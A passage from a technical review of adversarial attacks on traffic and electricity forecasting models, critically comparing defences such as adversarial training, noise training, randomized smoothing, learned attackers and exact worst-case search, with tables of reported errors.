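The learned policy has the lowest average error under attack in all four comparisons, but its lead over random selection is 2.4 standard errors at best (PEMS-BAY, random attack) and between 0.7 and 1.4 in the others. Under TNDS on PEMS-BAY, its root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, is 4.45, compared with 4.47 for random selection. Training a second network is hard to justify for a gain this small, unless the steadier results are worth having in themselves.

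An earlier comparison by Liu, Liu and Jiang favoured TNDS. On PEMS-BAY, training with TNDS gave errors about 0.07 to 0.11 mph lower than training with random selection when attacks chose sensors at random, by degree or by PageRank. The reported standard deviations were small, but none were given for the clean errors, so those deviations may come from repeating the attacks on one trained forecaster. In the 2023 experiments, with five runs, the differences under the same three attacks were about 0.01 mph, and neither method was better under all three.

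Two older graph networks, STGCN and ASTGCN, gained less from adversarial training when Liu, Zhang and Liu repeated the PEMS-D4 experiment with them. After training with random selection, STGCN's error was 39.8 under random attack and 50.6 under TNDS, though the TNDS figure had a standard deviation of 11.2. ASTGCN's errors were 60.9 and 69.6. Its clean error was 27.3 without adversarial training and 34.7 after random selection, so its error under TNDS was at least twice either figure. Training with TNDS instead raised ASTGCN's clean error less, to 29.6, but didn't help either network against TNDS.

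*Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting*, a 2025 study of another traffic model, found that adversarial training only slightly improved the model's robustness to random noise.

### Did fewer altered sensors really help?

Liu, Zhang and Liu found that a forecaster trained with a small share of altered sensors did better than one trained with a large share, although they had expected that altering more sensors would give more protection. The training loss was also unstable with 80% of sensors altered and steadier with 10%. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the forecaster becomes too specialised to the altered sensors.

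The training curves are weak evidence of overfitting. An overfitted model has a low error on its training data and a much higher error on new data, and an unstable training loss shows neither. The model also has no fixed set of sensors to specialise in, because each training step draws a new 80% of them, although any two draws share at least 60% of all sensors.

It seems more likely that the training task was too hard. If an attacker can shift 80% of the readings by half their range, only 65 of the 325 sensors in PEMS-BAY still give true values, and they aren't labelled. The forecaster may then do best by ignoring most of the input, as a linear forecaster does when the training budget is too large. That would be underfitting, and the error would be high on the training data too.

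The comparison also changes two things at once, because altering 80% of the sensors at the same ε makes the attack much stronger overall as well as more widespread. By the upper limit on damage given above, altering 80% of the sensors with ε = 0.18 would match altering 10% with ε = 0.5. Training at both settings would show whether it is better to concentrate the changes or spread them. Until then, the result supports altering a small share of the sensors only when the changes are very large.

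Training on attacks that altered 10% of sensors carried over to attacks that altered more. In tests with 40% to 100% of sensors altered, the policy-trained forecaster did better than the other adversarially trained ones. When the attack altered every sensor, the improvement was 14% on PEMS-BAY and 3% on PEMS-D4.

### Attacks on one stretch of road

An average over the whole network can hide large errors at a few sensors. After random-selection training, TNDS raised the average error on PEMS-BAY by 0.31 mph over the clean error. An extra 20 mph of error at five of the 325 sensors would produce the same increase.

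Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, tested this kind of local attack. The attacker targets a connected stretch of five sensors and alters their readings and those of their immediate neighbours to make the forecaster predict a jam. To make the false data look like real congestion, the attack penalises readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or change abruptly over time, rather than setting a fixed limit on the size of a change.

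Liu, Zhang and Liu's training method gave little protection. Across 15 combinations of forecaster and data set, it reduced the error on the targeted stretch in ten and increased it in five, with a median reduction of 6%. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the error fell only from 41.1 to 39.7 mph. The forecaster STTN was an exception, with reductions of 49% and 63% on two of the three data sets. Some errors are implausibly large, up to 105 mph for one forecaster in Los Angeles, so limiting forecasts to possible speeds would prevent part of the damage.

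These attacks need not make larger changes than those used in training. In one example, the false readings fell only from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, yet the ordinary forecaster predicted 31 mph. The problem is more likely that training minimised the average error over all sensors, which made its search poorly suited to finding changes that ruin the forecast for one road.

Zhang also trained forecasters on the congestion-shaped attack itself and then extended it to sensors further away. The next table gives the error on the targeted stretch.

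| Sensors altered in the test | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, PEMS-BAY | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and immediate neighbours, as in training | 14.4 | 13.7 | 36.7 |
| Up to two connections away | 16.1 | 25.6 | 38.1 |
| Up to three connections away | 18.8 | 34.8 | 43.2 |

STGCN lost most of its protection, whereas Graph WaveNet had coped well when the share of randomly chosen sensors rose from 10% to 20%. The arrangement of the altered sensors may explain much of the difference. An attack that spreads outwards from one road leaves the forecaster with no true readings nearby. If the attacker picks 20% of sensors at random instead, the chance that all five neighbours of a given sensor are false is 0.03%, so the forecaster nearly always has some true readings nearby.

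Zhang's own remedy gives the forecaster an extra input from a detector that flags physically inconsistent readings. Compared with training on the attack alone, this lowered the error in 13 of the 15 combinations, but STGCN's error under the widest attack was still 32.8 mph.

A defender who expects local attacks should therefore include connected groups of sensors in training and measure the error where the attack is aimed. Using gradients to find the exact sensors to attack seems less important. Zhang compared ways of choosing five sensors to attack. Ranking them by degree, which requires only a public road map, did the most damage in three of four cases.

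The size of the groups can match what an attacker could take over at once, such as all the sensors that report through the same data feed. Even a small part of the input may be enough for the attack to succeed. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, the attacker could induce false forecasts of extreme weather by altering a smaller share of the observations than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies.

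## Should the training attack be fixed, random or learned?

A fixed training attack, such as doubling the last two hours of load, relies on one guess about what the attacker will do. Training on random noise avoids that guess, as does averaging the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. A third option is to train a second model to search for harmful changes while the forecaster learns to resist them. Random noise takes little compute to generate but seldom shifts the input in the most harmful direction. A learned attacker can find that direction, but it may produce only a narrow range of attacks.

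### Noise in training and noise at prediction time

Yoon and colleagues tested both uses of noise on DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution by generating many possible future paths. For noise training, they multiplied every value in the training data by 1 + ζ, drawing ζ from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so a load of 100 MW typically changed by about 10 MW. Unlike adversarial training, the noise altered the targets as well as the inputs.

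Randomized smoothing needs no retraining. For each future path, it adds fresh noise to the input and runs the forecaster once, then pools the paths to form the forecast. This helps when a network reacts sharply to one small change but not to similar ones, because most noisy copies of the input don't trigger the reaction. It does not change the mean forecast of a linear model, since the average of $w^\top(x+\epsilon)$ over zero-mean noise $\epsilon$ is just $w^\top x$. Training with noise does change a linear model, because it penalises large weights.

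The attacker in these experiments picks one future step and steers the forecast for that step. The attack's size is the L2 norm of the relative changes to the readings, so a size of 0.6 allows a 6% change to each of 96 readings or a 60% change to one. The next table gives the error at the first forecast step as a percentage of the true values. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 50%, except on Electricity, where it was 10%.

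| Data | Attack size | No defence | Smoothing | Noise training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | 0.6 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| | 1.4 | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 20.2 |
| M4 (daily series) | 0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| | 0.6 | 25.4 | 22.6 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| | 1.4 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| Traffic | 0 | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| | 0.6 | 46.7 | 41.2 | 35.9 | 35.6 |
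| | 1.4 | 57.3 | 49.2 | 58.0 | 53.1 |
| Electricity | 0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| | 0.6 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| | 1.4 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Noise training cut the error under the medium attack by about half or more on three of the four data sets. Most of this protection disappeared under the largest attack, except on exchange rates. At the last forecast step on M4, the noise-trained model had a higher error under the largest attack than the ordinary model (49.3% compared with 44.2%).

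The protection probably runs out because noise is spread over many directions. Across 96 readings, 10% noise has a typical L2 norm of 0.98, which is larger than the medium attack's 0.6. But the noise typically moves the input by only 0.1 in any single direction, whereas the attack is concentrated in a harmful one. Noise is also equally strong at every hour, although *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* found that the readings closest to the forecast were consistently the most vulnerable.

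A second experiment by Yoon and colleagues is better evidence of transfer, because its test attack is very different from the training noise. They appended one forged reading to the history and measured how far the later forecasts moved. On M4, doubling the new reading moved the ordinary model's forecasts by 26.9% and the noise-trained model's by 9.7%. Halving it moved them by 15.7% and 4.7%, respectively. On Electricity, doubling it moved them by 8.8% and 3.7%. Noise of 10% almost never doubles or halves a reading, so the protection extended to changes much larger than those in training, both upward and downward. A constant offset cannot explain the result, because the measure compares each model's forecasts with its own earlier forecasts.

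Noise training did little harm to accuracy here. Averaged over all forecast steps, error on clean data fell from 2.4% to 1.8% on exchange rates, from 13.1% to 12.7% on Traffic and from 7.5% to 6.7% on Electricity. The single-step figures in the table are less favourable, and smoothing with 50% noise clearly hurt accuracy on Traffic.

### The kind of noise matters

The defender still has to decide where to add the noise. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared two options for forecasting vehicle paths. They added noise either to a vehicle's past positions or to its past control inputs, such as acceleration, from which they recalculated the positions. Noise on the controls gives a smoother past path, which a real car is more likely to be able to follow.

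Their attacks also alter the controls. On data from German roundabouts, an attack with a limit of 0.25 metres raised the average error of one forecaster, Trajectron++, from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. The results with control noise depended heavily on whether the model had met such noise in training:

| Control noise, Trajectron++ | Clean error (m) | Error under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 4.99 |
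| 0.25 m, at prediction only | 0.53 | 2.82 |
| 0.25 m, in training and at prediction | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 1 m, at prediction only | 0.79 | 10.60 |
| 1 m, in training and at prediction | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Smoothing with too much noise that the forecaster had not seen in training doubled the damage, but training on the noise does not always help. For a second forecaster, ADAPT, adding control noise of 0.25 metres only at prediction time gave an error of 0.54 metres under the same attack. Adding it during training as well raised the error to 0.67 metres. Position noise of the same size at prediction time raised ADAPT's error from 0.66 to 1.58 metres. For each forecaster, Schumann and colleagues found at least one setting that helped against every attack they tried, but a defender would have to find it by testing.

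### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Smoothing has one advantage that noise training lacks, a mathematical limit on how much any attack can change the forecast. For forecasters of several series, Liu and colleagues state it as

$$\sup_{r}\,\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\le\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_F$$

The list $r$ holds one threshold per series. $G(r)$ is the smoothed forecaster's probability, on clean input, that every series is at or below its threshold. $G_\delta(r)$ is the same probability on input that an attacker has changed by $\delta$. "sup" means the two are compared at the thresholds where they differ most. There are $d$ series, and σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. The Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes across all series and hours.

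With ten series and σ = 0.1, the values used in the experiments, the factor $\sqrt d/\sigma$ is 31.6. If both the noise and the attack are measured relative to each reading, the bound for a 1% change to one reading is 0.316. An attack could then raise a forecast's 20% chance of load above 100 MW to at most about 52%, which is a loose but real limit.

Changing one reading by 3.2% brings the bound to 1. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for larger changes. The attacks in the experiments were far larger and could change each reading by up to half the largest value in the history, which is at least 50% of any reading. Using this full budget on all 96 hours of one series gives a norm of at least 4.9 and a bound of at least 155.

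A tighter bound is available. Yoon and colleagues cite a lemma from earlier smoothing research which limits how fast any smoothed quantity between 0 and 1 can change, however many inputs there are. Applied to the probability above, it gives

$$\sup_r\,\big|G(r)-G_\delta(r)\big|\le 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_F}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit for a 1% change to one reading falls from 32 percentage points to 4, and a 10% change, for which the first bound is 3.16, gets a limit of 38 points. This version also repairs a gap in the proof by Liu and colleagues, which counts $d$ noise values although the noise has one for every series and hour. Their bound is still true, because the tighter one implies it. Neither version says anything useful about the attacks they tested.

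Even a small gap in probability doesn't guarantee a small error. For example, a forecaster might repeat the last reading, 100 MW, and be smoothed with noise of 10 MW. If an attacker adds 5 MW to the reading, the mean forecast rises by 5 MW, just as it would without smoothing. But the largest gap in probability is only 20 points, compared with 100 for an unsmoothed forecast of a single number, because smoothing meets the guarantee by making the forecast vaguer.

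Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how far the forecast's quantiles move on average, which would be 5 MW in the example. Their main theorem gives the rate of movement only for vanishingly small attacks, but they also derive a constant for larger attacks if the forecaster rarely produces extreme values.

A known range for the forecast also gives a limit, in megawatts, on how far an attack can move it. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026), which applies smoothing to anomaly detection, starts from a bound of this kind. If every forecast lies between 0 and 200 MW and the smoothed one is 100 MW, an attack with an L2 norm of half of σ can't move it below 62 MW or above 138 MW. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) centres its guarantee on the smoothed model's own prediction, which an operator can calculate when the forecast is made. All these guarantees limit only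 how far the forecast moves, so it may still have been inaccurate before the attack.

The practical experiments also depart slightly from the theory. The theorem assumes that the true and forged readings receive the same noise, but the experiments scale the noise to each reading, so a forged reading twice as large as the true one receives twice the noise.

### An attacker that learns alongside the forecaster

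To prepare for indirect attacks, which distort the forecast for one series by altering a few others, Liu and colleagues train a distribution over attacks. For each series $i$, the learned attacker either leaves the history alone or adds a normally distributed change, whose mean and variance it learns. The probability of altering the series is

$$r_i=\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_i}{d\sum_j\gamma_j}}$$

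where the weights $\gamma_i$ are also learned and κ limits the expected number of altered series. With ten series, κ = 5 and equal weights, each series has a 50% chance of being altered, and the expected number is five. A single draw may alter more.

Under the formula, the attacker can use its full allowance only by giving all ten series equal weight. If it puts all its weight on five of them, it alters each of the five with a probability of 71%, and the expected number of altered series drops to 3.5.

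Training repeats two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the attacker to increase the expected squared error across all series.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the forecaster to give the true values a higher probability when the input contains the attacker's changes.

The defender doesn't know which series a real attacker will target, so the training attacker may alter any series, including ones that a real attacker would have to leave alone. The defender also doesn't know how many other series a real attacker will alter, and so must tune κ. Liu and colleagues set it to 5 throughout.

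The tests used DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several series jointly. The test attacks try to halve or double the forecast for chosen series at chosen hours by changing only other series. The deterministic attack runs PGD on all the inputs, then keeps only the changes to the series it altered most. The probabilistic attack uses the same kind of distribution as the training attacker. Both attacks have a different goal from the training attacker, but the deterministic attack is the harder test of transfer because it also uses a different search method.

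### Results in weighted quantile loss

A probabilistic forecast needs a measure that covers the whole distribution. For a quantile level α, the weighted quantile loss is

$$\text{wQL}(\alpha)=\frac{2\sum\big[\alpha\max(x-q,0)+(1-\alpha)\max(q-x,0)\big]}{\sum|x|}$$

where $x$ is the true value and $q$ the forecast quantile. If the true load is 100 MW and the forecast's 90% quantile is 120 MW, the loss is 0.04. If that quantile is only 80 MW, the loss is 0.36, because the load should rarely exceed it. The study averages over the levels from 10% to 90%. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the average equals the absolute error as a share of the true value.

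In the next table, "smoothing" means a noise-trained model with smoothing added, so the difference between the two middle columns is the effect of smoothing alone.

| Data and test attack | Limit on altered series | No defence | Noise training | Smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, deterministic | No attack | 0.2283 | 0.1573 | 0.1529 | 0.1837 |
| | 3 | 0.2150 | 0.1884 | 0.1890 | 0.1687 |
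| | 9 | 0.4635 | 0.4058 | 0.4240 | 0.1970 |
| Electricity, deterministic | No attack | 0.2853 | 0.2288 | 0.2176 | 0.2154 |
| | 9 | 0.8282 | 0.8412 | 0.8327 | 0.7503 |
| Electricity, probabilistic | 1 | 0.4364 | 0.5923 | 0.5940 | 0.4935 |
| | 3 | 0.7245 | 0.5738 | 0.4581 | 0.8079 |
| | 5 | 0.9143 | 0.8422 | 0.9276 | 0.5265 |
| | 9 | 1.0317 | 0.8139 | 0.8919 | 0.6466 |

The Traffic result is the strongest evidence for using a learned attacker. When attacks could alter up to nine series (in practice eight, since two of the ten are targets), training against a learned attacker cut the loss by 57%, compared with 12% for noise training and 9% for smoothing. The training attacker altered about half the series on average, so the protection carried over to attacks that altered more series and used a different goal and search method.

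On Electricity, the same method reduced the loss by only 9% under the widest deterministic attack. With 30% noise instead of 10%, smoothing did slightly better than the learned attacker (a loss of 0.7335 against 0.7503), although its loss on clean data was higher.

Under the probabilistic attack on three series, the model trained with the learned attacker did worse than the undefended one (0.8079 compared with 0.7245), but the error bars are ±0.28 and ±0.24, so this could easily be chance. The results across different numbers of altered series are more suggestive. The method did worse than no defence with one or three altered series and much better with five or more, which is how a forecaster that had adapted to attacks on about five series would behave. This pattern didn't hold on a set of taxi-trip series, where the learned attacker gave the lowest loss of all four options at every limit.

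The ranking also depends on the error measure. Under the widest deterministic attack on the Electricity dataset, the model trained against the learned attacker had a lower quantile loss than the undefended model, but its mean forecast had a higher average percentage error (125% versus 101%). A utility that schedules plants from the mean forecast alone would have been worse off with the defence.

### When a learned attacker broadens protection

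In the earlier example with three load readings, training against a doubled first reading left the forecaster exposed to a doubled second reading. An attacker that searched again after each update would have switched to the second reading, and training would then have brought that reading's weight back down. If the defender ends up with equal weights, doubling any one reading raises the forecast by 26%, compared with a worst case of 52% after fixed training. The clean squared error is the same in both cases, apart from the offset that fixed training also introduced.

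Alternating training is not guaranteed to reach that balance. If the attacker always targets only the weakest reading, the forecaster can shift its weight from one reading to the next indefinitely, and the result depends on when training stops. An attacker that spreads its changes at random gives every reading some chance of being changed, which favours the formula used by Liu and colleagues.

A learned attacker is also limited by the changes it can represent. Their attacker alters a whole series at a time, with normally distributed changes, so it may never produce a forgery confined to the last two hours. Its search could also stall, for instance on a change that the forecaster has learned to recognise and correct, and further training would then add little protection against other attacks. Random noise can't stall in this way, because it doesn't depend on the forecaster.

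The learned attacker failed most clearly when Liu and colleagues repeated the Traffic experiment with Informer, which forecasts single values instead of a distribution, and kept the other settings unchanged. When the attack could alter at most nine series, the mean squared error was 1.31 without defence, 0.83 with noise training, 0.81 with smoothing and 2.18 with the learned attacker. The error bars are at most ±0.05, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Training with the learned attacker also raised Informer's error on unaltered data from 0.055 to 0.064. When Informer had to forecast 168 hours ahead instead of 24, all four versions had errors between 1.18 and 1.29.

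Liu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the settings that suited DeepVAR may have made the attacker too strong or too narrow for Informer. The defender could check this by varying κ and the size of the changes, which the study did not do for the learned attacker. Drawing κ at random during training, so that attacks range from one series to nine, might fix the weakness on Electricity, but this is untested. For now, noise training is a sensible baseline because it is much simpler, and a learned attacker is only worth using if it beats noise training on the defender's own forecaster.

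Learned attackers may become faster to use. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator that produces a harmful change to a time series in a single pass through a network, and reports attacks of comparable quality to strong existing methods in less time. The PGD training for wind power needed 100 steps per example, so a generator could save much of that computation, unless keeping it up to date with the forecaster takes as much as it saves. *GENADA* proposes the generator as an attack, and whether it helps train a robust forecaster is still an open question.

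## How thoroughly must the defender search for harmful inputs?

During training, the defender searches for input changes that damage the forecast, and training does not protect against harmful changes that the search misses. A longer search finds more harmful changes but slows every pass through the data. Tang and colleagues applied fixed templates once instead of searching. Most other defenders take one or more gradient steps, and for small networks they can calculate the worst case exactly.

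### One step or many

FGSM, BIM and PGD all follow the update rule given earlier for BIM. With an L∞ budget, each step moves every input by α in the direction that raises the error, and clipping keeps the total change to each input within ε. They differ in their starting points and their steps.

| Search | Starting change | Step size α | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Zero | ε | 1 |
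| BIM | Zero | Usually smaller than ε | Several |
| PGD | Random, each input between −ε and ε | Usually smaller than ε | Several |

Under an L2 budget, each step has length α in the direction of the gradient itself, and if the total change to the input is longer than ε, the search shrinks it to length ε.

A forecaster with two inputs shows what the extra steps can find. Suppose that changing its two load readings by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ MW moves the forecast by

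$$\delta_1-0.5\,\delta_2+0.2\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The last term makes each reading's effect depend on the other reading, as often happens in a neural network. The forecast is already 1 MW too high, and the attacker may change each reading by up to 4 MW.

At the unaltered input, raising the first reading or lowering the second raises the forecast. FGSM therefore jumps to (+4, −4). The forecast rises by 4 + 2 − 3.2 = 2.8 MW, bringing the error to 3.8 MW.

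BIM with steps of 2 MW also reaches (+4, −4) after two steps, but it then recomputes the gradient. With the first reading 4 MW higher, the slope for the second reading is −0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = +0.3, so raising the second reading now increases the error. After six steps in total, BIM reaches (+4, +4), where the error is 6.2 MW.

The worst change is (−4, +4), which makes the forecast 8.2 MW too low. BIM misses this change because it begins by enlarging the existing positive error. PGD would find it from a random start such as (−3, +2), where the forecast is already too low. Other starts lead back to (+4, +4), so a careful tester runs PGD from several starts and keeps the most harmful result.

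### Step size and number of steps

A search that starts from the unaltered input can reach the edge of the budget only if the step size times the number of steps is at least ε. Crossing from one edge to the other takes a total movement of at least 2ε. In the example, BIM needed 12 MW of movement within a 4 MW budget because it first moved the second reading the wrong way.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) sets the number of BIM steps to the smaller of $4+\varepsilon/\alpha$ and $1.25\,\varepsilon/\alpha$. With a step size α of 0.01, that gives about 6 steps for a budget ε of 0.05 and 29 for a budget of 0.25. This is enough to reach the limit of the budget but leaves few steps for changing direction. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether the error rises, as Heinrich and colleagues did, is a better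 way to choose the number than any formula.

Even a long gradient search can fail to find the inputs that harm a vulnerable model. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, the gradient-based attack PGD raised the error of the pretrained forecaster TimesFM by a factor of up to 50. Another pretrained forecaster, TimeMoE, resisted PGD but was vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

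### How one-step training can collapse

In image classification, training with FGSM, a single-step attack, sometimes fails abruptly. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, can drop to 0% within a few passes through the data while accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy on clean images stays high, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) notes, so a defender who never tests with a multi-step attack may not notice the failure.

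FGSM moves every input with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the budget, so the network can learn to resist changes of that size and remain vulnerable to smaller ones. For example, a 4 MW change to a forecaster's input might no longer move the forecast, while a 2 MW change still moves it by 3 MW. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in classifiers, shortly before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Discouraging such examples during training prevented the collapse.

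*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden, learned response to a particular trigger. On this account, the network learns to recognise the training attack, much as a load forecaster might learn to recognise the edges of a scaled block.

Starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse, a finding that *SORA* credits to *Fast is better than free*. Even without a fix, the collapse does not happen in every run. In a control experiment for *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), FGSM training collapsed with one of three random seeds. That paper reports that PGD training takes 3.48 times as long as FGSM training, which makes using one step very tempting.

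A forecaster trained with FGSM could fail in the same way. Attacking it with PGD at the same budget would show whether it does, but the FGSM-trained forecasters described next were not tested this way.

### What the forecasting experiments tested

Krishan and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict a household's daily power use from about 1,400 days of data, which they scaled to between 0 and 1. In *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, Galib and Bashyal (2023) trained seven kinds of network to forecast electricity use, temperature, humidity, wind speed and hurricane intensity. They used budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 and five steps for BIM and PGD. Both studies added altered examples to the clean training data. The table gives the RMSE for the household network at its largest budget, 0.25, and for Galib and Bashyal's LSTM on regional electricity use.

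| Data | Attack in training and test | Clean, ordinary network | Attacked, ordinary network | Attacked, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | FGSM | 0.076 | 0.375 | 0.093 |
| | BIM | 0.076 | 0.458 | 0.107 |
| Regional electricity | FGSM | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| | BIM | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| | PGD | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The reductions are large, but every row uses the same attack for training and testing, so they don't measure transfer to other attacks. The benefit also varied by task. On hurricane intensity, the LSTM's error under PGD rose slightly after adversarial training, from 0.28 to 0.30.

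Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is the strongest of the three attacks, which would be odd if the budgets were equal. Unequal budgets are a likelier cause than the one they suggest, because they tuned the settings separately for each attack and model. They suggest that BIM does less damage because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. They also appear to have tested the adversarially trained networks on inputs altered to fool the original networks. An attacker who searched for new inputs to fool the adversarially trained networks would probably do more damage.

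Krishan and colleagues' headline result is a 72.41% lower error on the household data, but the reduction on altered data was 67%. The average error under BIM was 0.291, and the trained network's error on altered data was 0.095. The 72.41% figure matches the fall from 0.291 to the network's error on clean data, 0.080.

They also claim that their defences are transferable, meaning that the same method worked on a second data set, where a new network predicts how many days a hard disk has left before it fails. They trained that network against the same attacks. The result suggests that the method suits more than one problem, but it isn't evidence that a forecaster trained against FGSM withstands BIM.

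The hard-disk data include one test at an attack strength not used in training. In a second defence, Krishan and colleagues altered the gradients inside the network during training, at a fixed strength of 7. Under FGSM with a budget of 3, this network's error was 0.125, no better than the undefended network's 0.124. It did much better than the undefended network at larger budgets.

Madabhushi and Dewri did test another attack family. Their training attacks altered only the latest reading of household power, but they tested on gradual ramps over many readings and on the constant surges of 1 to 100 kW described earlier. After FGSM training, the feed-forward network detected 80% of ramp readings, up from 52%.

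More search steps did not reliably help. BIM training made the recurrent network worse at detecting surges, and PGD training raised its detection rate only from 51% to 56%, whereas FGSM training raised it to 95%. One possible reason is that Madabhushi and Dewri reversed the gradient step, so their search favors changes that keep the forecast accurate, and searching more thoroughly produces milder examples. There is also little to search for when only one reading can be altered. Random surges of 4 to 13 kW, added without computing any gradient, worked about as well as the gradient methods for the feed-forward network. They helped the recurrent network less than FGSM did, and they worsened a third network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers.

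### Calculating the worst missing inputs

An exact search finds the most harmful input, so more search steps could not find a worse one. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* uses an exact search for an attacker who blocks weather inputs instead of altering them. The forecaster is a small network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $a$ of its inputs and outputs $z=\max(0,a)$, so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs $a$. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear.

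Mixed-integer programming handles problems of this kind, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable $v$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, with the constraints

$$z\ge a,\qquad z\ge 0,\qquad z\le uv,\qquad z\le a-l(1-v)$$

where $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper limits on $a$, calculated beforehand. When $v=1$, the first and last constraints force $z$ to equal $a$. When $v=0$, the middle two force it to zero. Six more variables record which weather inputs the attacker blocks and the operator therefore replaces with zero or the average. The solver then finds the highest and lowest possible forecasts.

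Mixed-integer programming is unnecessary for six inputs, because there are only 64 ways to block them and the defender could run the network on all 64. It is more useful when the attacker can block many inputs, or can change them to any value within a set limit. The same study also solves the second case exactly, but it did not run PGD on those changed inputs, which would have shown how much the faster search misses.

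The solver took about 50 milliseconds per example, or half an hour for one pass through 32,000 examples. Running many searches in parallel cut the time per pass to 1.7 minutes. That is practical for a network with 70 hidden units, but large networks can take far longer.

The exact search also showed that blocking every input is often not the most harmful attack. When the attacker wanted a low forecast and the operator filled gaps with averages, the most harmful attack usually blocked three inputs, even when the attacker could block all six.

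The study reports that training on these attacks raised clean error by 1%, meaning roughly one percentage point. Clean MAPE on the test data rose from 6.07% to 6.88% after training with average values as substitutes and to 6.95% with zeros, a relative increase of 13% to 14%. The study also reports that training more than halved how far attacks shifted the forecast, but the error against the true load may not have halved. The test results may also be too optimistic, because the study split the training and test hours at random and kept the weights that did best on the test set.

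One result does concern an attack that differs from the training attack. Substituting zeros is generally a stronger attack than substituting averages, since it disrupts the forecast more, and the network trained with zeros could resist average substitutes better than the network trained with averages.

### Stopping where a detector would notice

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* replaces the perturbation budget with an attack detector. Its forecaster, SpaceTime, is a state-space model, which summarises past readings in a hidden state that it updates at each time step. SpaceTime uses the past 84 hours of one customer's electricity use to predict the next 12.

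After the forecaster's ordinary training, the PGD search described earlier alters windows of data in steps of fixed L2 length until the next step would set off the detector. The forecaster is then trained further on the altered windows. On the electricity data, 1,000 altered windows, or 3% of the training data, were enough for this further training.

The study compares two detectors against an ordinary limit on the input change. The first compresses each window to two numbers, rebuilds it from them and raises an alarm if the rebuilt window differs too much from the original. The second raises an alarm when readings are too far from earlier forecasts. Each forecaster faced attacks under its own limit. The last column was calculated for this report from the other columns.

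| Limit on the attack | Clean MAE | Attack size (L2) | MAE under attack | MAE per unit of attack | Added MAE per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding detector | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast-error detector | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary input limit | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The reported gain of up to 10% is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39. But the error under attack includes the forecaster's error without any attack, and dividing by a larger attack shrinks this part. Subtracting this clean error reverses the order and puts the rebuilding detector last, though by little. The electricity results therefore don't show that a detector limit produces a more robust forecaster. They also don't include the original forecaster's error under attack, so the overall benefit of the training is unknown. The gains of 3% to 16% on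 the three other data sets are easier to interpret because the attacks on the original and trained forecasters were equally large.

There is still a good argument for a detector limit, which lets training include large changes that would pass the operator's checks but exceed a small budget. In some state-space models, an attacker can drive the hidden state to extreme values while the detector's score stays low.

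The training covers only attacks that one detector misses at one threshold. If the utility later replaces the detector or raises the threshold, attacks outside the training set can get through unnoticed. An operator used to several false alarms a month may also dismiss a real alarm.

A search that stops at the first alarm is also less thorough than ordinary PGD, which clips the change and continues along the edge of the budget. In the two-input example, stopping at the limit would have ended the search at (+4, −4) with an error of 3.8 MW and missed the 6.2 MW error that BIM found by reversing direction.

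### A simple attack that beat PGD

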